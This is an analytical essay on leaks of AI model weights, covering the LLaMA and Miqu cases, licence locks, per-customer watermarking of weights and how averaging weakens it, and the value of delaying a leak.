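In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Soon afterwards, a member of the message board 4chan posted a link for downloading it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In a letter to Meta that June, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days, "regrettably, but predictably". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered letting researchers run the model in a sandbox that Meta controlled. Estimating *p* from this case would require the number of approved researchers.

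Meta requested takedowns, and at least one online copy disappeared, as Vice reported, but the BitTorrent copy stayed available. Music companies had the same problem two decades earlier, when they closed central download sites fairly easily but people moved to networks with no central site to close. Nellis reported in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Meta nevertheless said it would keep releasing models to approved researchers. Its spokesperson told Vice that the strategy balanced "responsibility and openness".

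A second leak followed in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was Mistral's. VentureBeat quotes him as blaming "An over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model leaked even though Mistral had made it for only a few selected customers.

Mensch described Miqu as an old model, based on Meta's Llama 2, but The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. A model that its developer has moved on from may still be among the best the public can get.

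Neither the LLaMA leak nor the Miqu leak tested a license lock, because Meta gave researchers plaintext weights and the Miqu leaker apparently had plaintext weights too. A lock might well have made a difference, since an over-enthusiastic employee may share a file on a disk but not bother to extract the weights from a running program. Encryption can lower *p* for impulsive recipients even if it doesn't stop determined ones.

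I know of no equally clear leak from 2025 or 2026, though two episodes came close. In August 2025, web pages for OpenAI's gpt-oss models appeared briefly before the official release, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. The accounts behind the pages included members of OpenAI's team, so this looks like a premature upload of models that OpenAI was about to publish anyway.

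In April 2026, a group gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The group guessed where to find the model, using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group used a hosted model and did not have its weights, although the headline says "leaked". It still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, but Anthropic could end it, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

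Skeptics of recall emphasize this difference. The senators wrote that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". Casper and colleagues see "no reliable way" to stop the use of existing copies. They also think tying models to secure hardware could help safety only in niche applications, partly because the specialized hardware is a barrier for developers with fewer resources. A locked model becomes an open-weight model as soon as somebody publishes its plaintext weights.

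### Fewer recipients and marked copies

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing fewer recipients and vetting them carefully. If vetting lowers *p* from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a leak among 20 recipients falls from 2% to 0.2%. The developer could also require each customer to limit the number of employees with administrator rights, which lowers the effective *N*. At that point, vetting does more than the lock to prevent a leak, and the lock mainly guards against thieves and accidents. However, everyone else has to do without the model.

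Vetted customers are also easy to sue. Denuvo had to file its lawsuit without knowing who voices38 was, whereas a developer who approves recipients has each one's name, address and signed contract. The threat of a lawsuit should deter most companies, although damages wouldn't get the weights back. It is less likely to deter an individual with no money, and it won't deter a foreign state.

To sue the right customer, the developer needs to know whose copy leaked. It can give each customer *i* a slightly different version of the weights,

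*W*ᵢ = *W* + *E*ᵢ

where *E*ᵢ is a pattern of tiny changes that serves as that customer's mark. If a copy appears online, the developer looks for each pattern in turn. Casper and colleagues describe marks of this sort, and others that train a model to respond to certain inputs in an unusual way. Marks that depend on the software that generates the text are less useful, because the recipient can switch them off.

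Customers who cooperate can weaken such marks. If *m* of them average their copies, the result is

*W* + (*E*₁ + … + *E*ₘ) / *m*

so each mark shrinks to 1/*m* of its original strength. Biddle and colleagues warned that averaging does serious damage to marks in media files. They also expected a hard time in court, since detection is statistical and sometimes wrong. But they thought people would feel uneasy about sharing a file that might contain their identity, particularly because they could never be sure they had removed it.

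Marking is hard to combine with the simplest way of distributing encrypted weights, which gives all customers the same file and master key. A leaked copy or key could then have come from any of them. The loader could add a mark after decryption, but a recipient who copies the weights before that step gets an unmarked version. A developer that wants to trace leaks should therefore mark each customer's copy before encrypting it. For a 1,000-gigabyte model with 10,000 customers, that means storing or generating 10 million gigabytes.

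The two leaks give mixed evidence on whether marks deter anyone. Mensch said the Miqu copy was watermarked. Mistral knew it came from a customer's employee, perhaps because of the watermark, but the watermark had not stopped the employee. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracking down leakers, and that Meta did not seem to have acted on this in the following days. A mark is unlikely to deter people who don't know about it or don't expect the developer to use it.

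### What a delay is worth

Even if somebody eventually publishes the weights, the lock may have delayed publication. Game publishers pay for this kind of delay. The economist William Volckmann studied how cracks of Denuvo affected revenue for 86 games released between 2014 and 2022. He estimated sales from user reviews and player counts on the Steam store, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. A crack in the first week reduced a game's total revenue by 20% on average, while one after six weeks reduced it by about 5%.

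After twelve weeks, the average loss was close to zero. Volckmann therefore saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, as Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reported. Some players dislike Denuvo enough that removing it might bring in extra sales, according to heise online's *Games*. The estimates depend on how well reviews and player counts track sales, but the basic pattern makes sense because games sell mostly when they are new.

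AI models also lose commercial value quickly when better ones come out. A lock that held for a year might protect most of a model's lifetime revenue. For the same reason, a two-year-old model may not be worth the cost of running a license server.

Dangerous capabilities don't fade in the same way. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model has replaced it. A publisher keeps the money it earned before a crack, but a developer who delays a leak by three months prevents three months of misuse, and any harm after that is just as bad as it would have been earlier.

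Delay reduces the harm if defenders use the time. If selected companies get a model that is good at finding software flaws six months before anyone else, they can fix many of the flaws it would find, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit if the model later leaks. Delay helps much less when the defense is slow to build, such as a new vaccine, or when it depends on millions of people updating old equipment.

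A leak also matters less if the public is about to get something equally capable by other means. Say the lock delays a leak by *D* months, and an open-weight model of the same ability appears after *G* months. The leak then gives the public

max(*G* − *D*, 0)

months of extra access. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. With *G* = 9 and *D* = 3, the leak brings the capability forward by six months, and with *D* = 9 it makes no difference. But if every developer withholds a particular capability because it is so dangerous, *G* could be many years, and a delay of a few months would prevent only a small part of the harm.

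The size of *D* is also uncertain. Unlike a game cracker, an approved recipient may have a working copy on the first day. Any delay then depends on when they decide to publish it, which the lock does little to influence.
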